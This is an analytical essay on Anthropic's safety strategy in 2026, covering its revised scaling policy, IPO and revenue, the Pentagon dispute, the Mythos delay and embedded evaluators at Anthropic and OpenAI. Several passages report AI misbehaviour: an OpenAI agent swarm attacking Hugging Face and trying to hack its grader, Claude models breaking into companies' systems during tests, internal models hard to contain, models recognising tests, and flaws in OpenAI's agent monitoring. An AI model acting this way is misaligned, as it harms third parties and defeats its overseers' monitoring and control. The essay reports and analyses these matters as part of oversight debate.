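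Karnofsky also argues that a pause by Anthropic alone would probably backfire. Because Anthropic couldn't prove its models were dangerous, it would look alarmist, and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He thinks some rivals would see the pause as an opportunity. On this view, some labs would race whatever the others did, so they aren't in a prisoner's dilemma that mutual trust could resolve.

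He argues that goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable. The first policy led Anthropic to build much better defences against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its safeguards, because many departments had to cooperate to meet a public target. The Roadmap has had some similar early success. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026, nearly three months early, the company completed an automated system for finding jailbreaks that was meant to match all the outsiders in its paid bug-hunting programme. But a company that chooses its own goals can choose ones that don't slow it down.

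### The critics' replies

Many critics accept that the old promise was unworkable but still object to how Anthropic used it. Mowshowitz argues that employees had told outsiders the policy would bind the company, and that people relied on this when deciding whether to work for Anthropic or support it. He credits Anthropic with admitting the change before the time came to pause. But he thinks its new commitments deserve less trust, and that agreements between labs, or between labs and governments, will now be harder to reach. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that the promise was binding.

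Anthropic may have lost some goodwill among its staff over the change. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* mentions reports that the safety researcher Mrinank Sharma left earlier in 2026 partly because of changes to the policy.

Williams and Freund disliked version 3 at first but came to see it more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer honesty to a promise the company wouldn't keep. But they point out that an actual pause would have been a credible sign of danger, and that a report that admits high risk while justifying a release won't get the same reaction. They also worry that other companies will copy the retreat but not the new reports. They argue that if the problem is that no lab can act alone, Anthropic should push harder for regulation than it has.

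Karnofsky may well be right about what a lone pause would achieve, but his argument is a problem for the theory that rivals follow a good example. The promise to pause was the most demanding part of the policy. Anthropic offered it as a model for the industry for more than two years, then decided that its rivals would not do the same. Rivals did adopt less demanding parts of the policy, a published list of dangers and a process for checking them. Competitors could learn from Anthropic's retreat as well as from its example, as they could when General Motors failed to sell airbags in the 1970s.

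### The threshold of November 2026

Soon after adopting the new policy, Anthropic reached the kind of situation it had written the old one for. On 10 November 2026, shortly before its shares began trading, it disclosed that it had met its threshold for AI that accelerates AI research. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two would have before, with automation responsible for a substantial part of it. Anthropic based its decision on what it expects from future models, and said its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably hadn't reached the threshold.

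METR had reviewed the unredacted text of the relevant part of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR calculated 1.97 from the private figures and thought the public version understated the acceleration. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned toward thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. Outsiders can't check the later decision well, because Anthropic has withheld some of its forecasts to avoid helping competitors.

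The old policy would probably have forced Anthropic to pause or slow down at a threshold like this until it had much stronger security. Anthropic must now pursue a list of safety goals instead. It plans to log all critical AI development, use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models, run ambitious security projects, and publish its findings for outside review.

Anthropic slowed down a little by choice. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports that the company delayed the start of its next model's training from November to January at the earliest, to strengthen its safeguards. This supports Karnofsky's claim that a company can hold back without a binding promise. But a company that sets its own pace can also stop slowing down once caution becomes expensive. Anthropic chose to wait only 14 days before using a new advanced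 model to help build the next one, although Amodei had recommended 60 to 90.

### Pressure on every lab and safety at every lab

A rough calculation illustrates Adler's objection that pressure to be safer doesn't make every lab safe. Suppose there are 12 labs, each with an independent 90% chance of being careful enough, and any careless one could cause a disaster. The chance that all 12 are careful is 28%. If a race to the top raises each lab's chance to 95%, the chance that all are careful rises to 54%. Although each lab has halved its chance of being careless, there is still a 46% chance that at least one is.

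Even if the objection is right, the same figures imply that the expected number of careless labs falls from 1.2 to 0.6, which is a large gain if the danger grows with their number. Karnofsky likewise sees scaling policies as a way to reduce risk at the margin rather than to make it low.

The history of safety frameworks mostly supports Adler's objection. Meta, his example of a slow follower, published its framework only after promising to at the Seoul summit. Some capable developers published nothing, and the frameworks that were published varied widely in quality. Even Anthropic, which published the first framework, made its strongest safeguards conditional on what other developers did. Version 3 of its policy shares Adler's premise. Anthropic's reason for not pausing alone is that the least careful developers would then determine the level of danger.

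Adler's remedy is to "lift the floor" with rules that bind every developer. Voluntary frameworks have given legislators something to copy, which may be their most important effect. So far the legal minimum is low, because a company can satisfy much of SB 53 by publishing a framework of its own design and following it. The law would also be hard to enforce against a developer in Hangzhou that puts its model weights online for anyone to download.

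## Anthropic's commercial success and what its safeguards cost

Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* points out that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in the same month that it raised $30 billion at a $380 billion valuation. Nine months later, its IPO valued it at about $1.5 trillion. In 2024, Clark bet that safer technology would make more money. Anthropic's sales have grown since then, but it is harder to establish that safety was the reason.

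### Revenue, customers and the stock offering

Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to about $17 billion in the third, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. By the end of October it was selling at a rate of $81 billion a year. Head Topics' *Anthropic raises $81.31 billion in record IPO, largest stock-market debut ever* also reports that 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the 12 months to September, up from just over 1,500 at the end of 2025.

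Profits are less certain. Anthropic made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter, then had an operating loss of $567 million in the third. The loss included a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations, without which the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz considers Anthropic profitable for the purposes that matter most. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research Partners, expects any return to profit to last only a quarter or two. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, almost all of it on computing. That total is nearly seven times the cash it held in September.

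On 18 November Anthropic and some of its early investors sold 980 million shares at $83 each. The sale raised $81 billion and was the largest stock offering on record, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026). Seven technology companies, led by Google and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of shares. Several of them sell chips or cloud services to Anthropic, so they gain from its growth as suppliers as well as shareholders.

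Anthropic's shares closed at about $97 on their first day of trading. Marketplace's *Anthropic unseats SpaceX as biggest IPO ever* (2026) puts the company's value that evening at $1.75 trillion, while The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026) puts it at $1.3 trillion. The higher figure appears to include stock options and other shares that staff haven't received yet.

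The best regular data on business customers come from Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software to more than 70,000 American organisations. In October 2026, 44.8% of Ramp's customers paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, according to *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* by Ramp's economist Kharazian (2026). Anthropic had first overtaken OpenAI in April (The Decoder, *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time*).

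Ramp's customers include many technology companies, and its index counts how many customers pay each lab, not how much they pay. The results may differ for large companies. EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality* describes a survey of 100 technology chiefs at some of the world's biggest companies, in which OpenAI received 56% of spending on models.

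In Ramp's data, 1% of businesses account for 80% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. Two clients, widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft, provide about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*.

### Why businesses choose a model

The survey most favourable to a safety premium dates from 2024, when the investment firm Menlo Ventures asked organisations why they switched models. Security and safety came first at 46%, followed by price at 44% and performance at 42% (quoted in Willison, 2024). These figures are close, and "security and safety" could mean keeping company data private. Menlo also noted that some businesses moved from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet when Claude became the state of the art.

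A year later, Menlo surveyed about 150 technical leaders and found that performance determined their choice of supplier (BigDATAwire). In the same survey, Anthropic led OpenAI in business use, 32% to 25%. Menlo has invested heavily in Anthropic (TechBriefly, 2025), so its market share figures call for some caution.

VentureBeat argues that businesses buy Claude because it is more predictable than its rivals, not because it is smarter, and Amodei says much the same. Even if they are right, these businesses are paying for reliability rather than protection against catastrophe.

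Businesses also change suppliers often. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI began growing faster than Anthropic among Ramp's customers. Kharazian suggested that developers liked OpenAI's latest products, and that high prices and strict data-storage terms were holding back Fable, Anthropic's most expensive model (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*). Anthropic had told Fable's users that it would keep their data for 30 days.

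The share of Ramp's customers that pay SpaceXAI, which sells xAI's Grok models, rose by 2.2 percentage points in October 2026, to 6.3%. The Future of Life Institute had given xAI a D for safety the year before, but this doesn't seem to have deterred many businesses. Kharazian thinks SpaceXAI could be the next Anthropic because it is following a similar path, with a strong coding tool and a popular agent. This is direct evidence that a rival might respond to Anthropic's success by copying its product strategy.

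Anthropic's values may still have helped it indirectly. The Economist reported in 2025 (in an article reprinted by Mint) that Anthropic decided early on not to build entertainment products, because they might be addictive, and focused on work instead. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributes the company's lead largely to that early focus on business customers. If so, an ethical decision led Anthropic to a very good market, even if nobody there paid extra for ethics. But rivals can enter the same market without sharing Anthropic's concern about addictive products.

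Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that the returns on its safety spending were unclear, according to Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*. It also told investors it believed that building trustworthy AI is a collective responsibility and "that the market will reward it". The company attributed customers' usage, and therefore its revenue, to new models. In one sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for research went to safety.

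The commercial reward for safety may depend on a disaster that hasn't happened yet. Ravi Mhatre of Lightspeed Venture Partners, a large investor in Anthropic, told The Economist that the focus on safety would pay off when models one day go badly wrong. But Anthropic warned in its filing that a serious incident at any frontier lab could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, as Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports. If customers blame every lab for one lab's accident, the careful labs lose much of their safety premium just when they would expect to benefit from it.

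### What people will pay for

Experiments give a clearer picture of which protections buyers value. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants. Each made six choices between imaginary subscriptions that differed in price and in how the company treated conversations. From these choices Zou calculated what each protection was worth:

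| Protection | Value per month |
|---|---|
| No human reviews the conversations | $11.20 |
| No sponsored answers | $6.46 |
| No training on the conversations | $2.97 |

The value users placed on avoiding human review rose to $15.24 for highly sensitive tasks. But the purchases were hypothetical, and only 18% of the users had ever paid for a plan with better privacy.

Claude did well on trust in the same survey. Among people who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT, 59% placed Claude higher, as did 66% of those who ranked both Claude and Google's Gemini. Yet Claude was the main assistant for only 7% of users, compared with 58% for ChatGPT. Among Claude's users, 76% put it among the three assistants they trusted most, compared with only 41% of people who knew of it but didn't use it. Using Claude may build trust in it, or people who already trust it may be more likely to use it.

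People will also pay for data security if they can be sure of getting it. In an experiment in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), participants offered close to the theoretically ideal price for a label guaranteeing that their data would not leak. The researchers suspect that participants offered this much because the label was a guarantee, whereas real labels rarely remove all doubt. The result fits the two-lab model, in which the premium shrinks when buyers can't recognise safety.

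Users and alignment researchers sometimes want the same thing. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which some participants used a more flattering chatbot. They found it slightly less useful than the ordinary version and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it for a future task. The difference is tiny, but it suggests that a lab would gain nothing by making its models more flattering.

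Businesses have their own idea of safety. When the Canadian company Cohere discusses "enterprise safety" in *Command A* (2025), its report on a model for business use, it concentrates on whether customers can adjust what the model refuses to do and whether the model treats people from different demographic groups alike, rather than on catastrophic risks.

None of these experiments let people pay for protection against catastrophe, but there is reason to expect they would pay little for it. Suppose a safeguard prevents $8 billion of expected harm a year, spread evenly over the world's 8 billion people. It is worth $1 a year to each person, customer or not. A customer who loses more than $1 worth of useful answers a year because of the safeguard is better off with a lab that leaves it out.

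### The Pentagon dispute

The best example of consumers rewarding Anthropic for restraint came after it refused to lift its limits on military use. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded unrestricted access to Claude for the armed forces. It threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk if the company refused, according to *Pathways to AGI* (2026). That label would end Anthropic's federal contracts and bar government contractors from working with it.

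Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon applied the label. Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, citing Politico, reports that Anthropic would not let its tools be used in certain offensive operations.

On 27 February, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply ChatGPT in place of Claude for classified work. *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the contract at up to $200 million. According to 9to5Mac, OpenAI said it had obtained the safeguards Anthropic had sought but failed to get.

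Many users were not reassured. Sensor Tower (2026), which tracks app use, found that Americans uninstalled ChatGPT that Saturday at nearly four times the previous day's rate. One-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's App Store rose by 775%, and Claude became the most popular iPhone app in the United States, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) reports that visits to Claude's website rose from 288 million in February to 722 million in March.

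The dispute doesn't explain all of this growth. Traffic to Claude's website was already rising fast in January, when it had 203 million visits. An Anthropic spokesperson told EMARKETER, for *Claude surges past ChatGPT on iOS*, that Claude had ranked 42nd in the App Store on 8 February and had been in the top ten almost every day since, so its climb began well before OpenAI's deal. ChatGPT returned to first place later in March.

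The direct financial effect was modest on both sides. The whole contract was worth roughly what Anthropic earned in a day in the third quarter, and consumers bring in only about 20% of its revenue. Some consumers are worth more to it than their subscriptions, however. In its filing, Anthropic described individual users as a "powerful top-of-funnel engine" because people who like Claude at home urge their employers to buy it. Anthropic overtook OpenAI among Ramp's customers in April, but it had already been gaining for a year.

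The label was a much bigger threat than the lost contract, because so many large companies do some work for the government. Anthropic still lists political retaliation among its business risks, and told investors that its positions on safety could lead to investigations, selective enforcement, visa decisions that affect its staff and unfavourable treatment in public purchasing. Arbel hopes the American government will use its contracts to reward careful labs, but here it used them to punish Anthropic for keeping limits.

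OpenAI's response gives mixed evidence of a demonstration effect. It took the contract Anthropic had lost, even though the damage to its reputation was predictable. But it felt the need to say that its contract contained the same protections. If it did get them, Anthropic's refusal may have made them easier to ask for. Either way, consumers could respond because the choice was public and easy to understand.

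### The delay to Claude Mythos

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos from general release between February and June 2026. In April it announced a preview and said the model was too dangerous to make public, mainly because of its skill at cyberattacks (Thompson, 2026, *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*). According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic said Mythos could find thousands of unpatched security holes across every major operating system and browser. Anthropic gave about forty companies access to the model. An unauthorised group also gained access on the day of the announcement, through a contractor's access to an outside supplier's systems.

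In June Anthropic released Fable, a version of Mythos with added safeguards, to the public. Somebody soon found a way around one of the safeguards, and the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic concluded that it had to switch off both models for all customers. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, appears to have reported the weakness. The Commerce Department lifted its restrictions in late June.

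In a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei includes the Mythos delay among decisions that were "very costly to us commercially". Businesses that would have paid for the model in the spring had to wait or use something else. But Anthropic could evidently afford the delay, since it made its first operating profit in the April to June quarter, when most customers still couldn't use its best model. On 28 May it announced that investors had valued it at $965 billion, up from $380 billion in February.

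The warnings may even have made Anthropic more attractive, because a model too dangerous to sell sounds impressive. Thompson sympathises with cynics who see such warnings as marketing, but he finds it plausible that the cautious release was justified.

Rivals soon offered comparable models. In protesting the government's order, Anthropic argued that other public models could find the same minor flaws without anyone bypassing their safeguards. By the third quarter it was struggling against OpenAI, whose new model, Astra, impressed Mowshowitz. The delay may have helped by giving software companies time to repair some of the flaws that Mythos could find. But it did not make waiting the norm, and it gave competitors a few months to catch up.

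### Safeguards against biological weapons

Anthropic loses customers more directly because of its biology safeguards. Amodei says the company tested how much its models help people with dangerous biology and found the results concerning. He says it has also seen and blocked possible attempts to misuse its models for bioweapons. The safeguards also block some legitimate research, and Amodei says competitors use them as a selling point against Anthropic.

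A biologist who can't get an answer from Claude has a good reason to try another model. In the two-lab model, the premium m for strict screening is negative, because a reputation for it drives some buyers away. A lab that cared only about profit would not copy this safeguard even if it cost nothing to build and caused no delay.

Anthropic reports that some labs have nevertheless adopted similar screening. Customers aren't asking for it, so the labs probably have other reasons, such as their own safety frameworks, their staff's concerns, or fear of what would follow an attack. Anthropic's example may have shown them how to do it. But competition for customers gives each lab a reason to screen a little less than the others.

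### Amodei's list and Calvin's list

In October 2026, Nathan Calvin of Encode listed nine things he found hard to reconcile with Anthropic's safety claims. Amodei replied with a list of choices from the same year that had helped safety and hurt the business. Mowshowitz summarises both lists, and the table groups their main items by subject.

| Subject | Amodei's costly choices | Calvin's contrary ones |
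|---|---|---|
| Law | Supporting California's SB 53 and export controls; calling for regulation in an essay | Proposing a federal bill that would override much state law and make it hard to block dangerous systems |
| Safeguards | Delaying Mythos; strict biology safeguards | Dropping the promise to pause; adding a weaker framework for legal compliance |
| Growth | Clashing with the Pentagon; refusing to sell to companies based in China | $500 billion of computing deals; an in-house chip team |
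| AI research | Publishing long reports on its models | Spending heavily on AI that speeds up AI research; letting Claude lead 26% of AI development tasks |
| Public conduct | Giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund | Telling Congress that Claude's hacking of outsiders was mainly due to misconfiguration; saying "you can't do safety from second place" |

Amodei regards the computing deals, the chip team and the use of AI in research as ordinary business that began before he called for pacing. He defends the changes to Anthropic's policies as necessary flexibility. He accepts that the company could have better handled the remark about second place, the draft bill and the letter to Congress that it later retracted.

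He also argues that much of what Calvin criticises follows from the race to the top, since a company has to stay at the frontier to have much influence and therefore needs chips, computing power and fast research. The argument is consistent, but the strategy is hard to judge from outside because a lab that cared only about winning would make the same investments.

Mowshowitz agrees that Amodei's choices came at substantial cost, although he thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. Costly choices are good evidence of sincerity, because a company that used safety only as advertising would avoid them. But if Amodei is right about the costs, they weaken the case that safety is profitable, because a rival would lose money by copying the safeguards and positions he lists.

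The race to the top could still work if rivals copied such choices to attract researchers or avoid embarrassment. Anthropic did not make that case strongly to investors. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as playing down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. Anthropic also warned investors that the rest of the industry might not adopt similar measures, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

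Anthropic's founders can accept losses for safety more easily than most executives. They share control of a special class of stock that carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, however many new shares the company issues. On the first day of trading, Amodei promised that Anthropic would not "bend to either business or political pressure". Outside shareholders can't outvote the founders on these matters, but they can sell, and a lower share price would make it more expensive to raise money and pay staff. A rival whose shareholders have more power might find Anthropic's example harder to follow.

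### Safety as a reason to compete

Thompson's explanation fits both lists. He argues that Anthropic feels justified in pursuing its business interests aggressively, and even in challenging the government, because it believes in its own commitment to safety. People who are sure they are the most responsible developers can see each new customer as a gain for safety, because that customer might otherwise have gone to a less responsible company.

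Thompson uses Fable as his example, asking why Anthropic released a version of Mythos if Mythos was so dangerous, and why it fought a government that was restricting it. He finds the commercial motive easy to understand. Labs have lost tens of billions of dollars building models that cheaper open models, mostly from China, soon imitated. If models become interchangeable, most of the profit may go to the companies that deal directly with users, so a lab can't afford to keep its best products from customers for long.

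This argument is hard to test. OpenAI faces the same commercial pressure and also releases powerful models quickly, so Anthropic might behave as it does without any special belief in its own virtue. Anthropic also gave up real opportunities in the Pentagon dispute and with Mythos, which a company looking only for excuses would probably not have done. Thompson's explanation works best for decisions where safety and profit seem to favor the same choice, because a sincere person has the least reason to question those.

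Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic kept its promise to pause while its valuation rose from about $4 billion to $183 billion, and dropped the promise in the month its valuation reached $380 billion. The writer doesn't claim that money caused the change, and the dates alone couldn't prove it. But the sequence is what one would expect if companies keep commitments until those commitments become a disadvantage, whatever their leaders believe.

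### Models that nobody can buy

Customers can reward or punish a lab only for products they know about. They have no influence over how it handles a model it keeps for internal use, because they never use that model and usually don't know what it can do. A lab could earn a good reputation by selling a carefully protected model while its own researchers used a stronger one with fewer safeguards.

Internal use matters more as labs rely on AI to build AI. Claude writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic ships, according to a June 2026 company report cited by Tech Trenches. Mowshowitz says Anthropic's business plan centers on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. A model that improves the next one is then worth a great deal to a lab even if the lab never sells it.

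Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that research done with AI could advance "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* adds that models could pass on flaws to their successors, and that those flaws would be hard to detect or repair. Models may also recognise when Anthropic is testing them, which limits what the tests can establish.

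On 24 November 2026, five days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. These models were far more powerful than the companies' public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

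OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. A decision not to sell a dangerous model looks like restraint to customers. It would make the public safer from misuse by strangers, but not from a model that escaped the lab's control or sabotaged its research. The lab would also lose the warnings that come from wide public use.

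Employees are in a better position than customers to respond. They can see how a lab treats its internal models, and if many refused to work on one they thought unsafe, management would have a strong reason to listen. But employees of a newly listed company also own shares in it, and anyone who leaves has less influence over what happens next.

Investors also know more than customers, mainly because the law requires companies to disclose risks when they sell shares to the public. Anthropic devoted 93 pages of its prospectus to risks, including the possibility that AI could threaten humanity. Demand for the shares was still so high that about half of the institutions that applied received none. An investor who expects a catastrophe to ruin every investment has little reason to pay less for Anthropic's shares.

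## Embedded evaluators and the call to slow down together

Outsiders mostly rely on a lab's own account of its internal models, and an embedded evaluator could give them a second account. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting such evaluators, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI the same day. By comparison, OpenAI took three months to follow Anthropic's safety framework with its own, and Meta took 17. But *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the essay in which Amodei made the commitment, also proposed two steps that no lab could take alone.

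### The promise of 12 September

Amodei gave two reasons for wanting to slow down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, although this had nothing to do with their task. The agents also tried to hack the system that graded them. They did little damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, just as badly aligned, might be able to take over the entire internet.

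Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier lab admits embedded evaluators, who check that it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models. Second, labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits on the speed of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic took the first step by itself, and Amodei called on governments to require other labs to do the same.

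Embedding evaluators also makes it more practical for labs to slow down together. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, rival firms find it easier to keep to a slower pace if each soon learns what the other has built. Evaluators inside both labs could tell them.

*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), from Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, explains why evaluators need to work inside AI labs. Outside testers used to examine a model shortly before its release, when the lab might already have been using it internally for a long time. Much of the danger also depends on the lab's monitoring and procedures, which testers can't judge from the model. Apollo argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development.

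Altman called the evaluators "a great idea" and promised more details soon, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right" but didn't outline any policy. It says he later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists Google DeepMind among the supporters of a slowdown, while Outlook India says the company did not endorse one.

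### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine describes four layers of control that the companies agreed to set up:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and in use.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
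3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. A committee of independent directors receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord created no new legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

Like the Seoul commitments of 2024, the accord was coordination without penalties. It covers more companies than Amodei's and Altman's promises but appears to require less of each. A firm could hire an auditor to check its controls without giving the auditor access close to an employee's.

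### Who the evaluators are and what they can see

In October Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* adds that Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. On 14 October METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to disclose any redactions or limits on access.

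The next day, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had started work at the company. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and with Accenture, on more limited terms. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish.

OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo will investigate whether models covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Goodfire will analyse models during training. METR will study alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.

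The table compares one arrangement at each lab. Its sources are Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and the reports already mentioned.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Selected models, training data, flagged behaviour and records of interventions |
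| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Only what four agreed questions about subversion require |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | Staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance; otherwise Apollo must involve OpenAI |
| Publication | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can publicly question | Public reports, with a right to explain the limits on the work |

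Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

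Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, credits OpenAI with choosing good partners without being forced to, but says the programme doesn't fulfil Altman's promise. He also notes that OpenAI presented the programme as a way to meet the accord and didn't mention the promise. If that was deliberate, the accord gave OpenAI an easier standard than the one it had adopted from Anthropic. Mowshowitz thinks neither lab gives evaluators all the access an employee would have, since even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect.

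Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is probably that Anthropic and OpenAI, unlike banks, choose their evaluators and could decline to invite them back.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 9 October, after Altman's promise but before the programme started, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

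The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because the evidence is inside the company. But even if OpenAI had good grounds for dismissing these three, staff will tell evaluators less if they believe an unguarded conversation could get them fired. That would weaken embedded evaluation, since Von Arx says employees help evaluators find their blind spots. Clear rules about what staff may tell evaluators would protect both staff and the company's secrets.

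### What outside evaluators have reported

The most informative findings so far come from a METR project that began before the autumn's promises. From 12 August to 29 October, METR used internal data and staff interviews to examine how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This project was separate from the embedded evaluators, according to a post by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

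METR published its results on 5 November. Scores on Anthropic's index of AI capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. Employees estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up one person's work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

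Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. If he is right, openness about AI research can help rivals speed up, a drawback that carmakers don't face when they publish crash data.

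METR agreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" by the time of the November report. Anthropic disclosed this itself five days after the report. McCandlish had already said the company would soon explain where it stood, so METR may not have caused the disclosure, but it gave outsiders something to compare the disclosure with.

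METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its production safeguards. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages of findings while the public got only a broad summary, and that the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

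### Why OpenAI followed so quickly

Anthropic's example clearly had some effect, since Altman answered the same day and adopted Amodei's phrase "employee-like access". But OpenAI was already moving in this direction. Its pilot with METR and Redwood ran from 21 July to 11 August, ending a month before the essay. OpenAI executives had suggested that leading labs should be willing to coordinate a slowdown if necessary, and Altman said the company had been discussing pacing for weeks.

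The summer's incidents gave both labs reason to act. Claude models had broken into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests in July, so Anthropic could not dismiss the Hugging Face incident as someone else's problem. The public was also alarmed. In the week of the essay, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, saying that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

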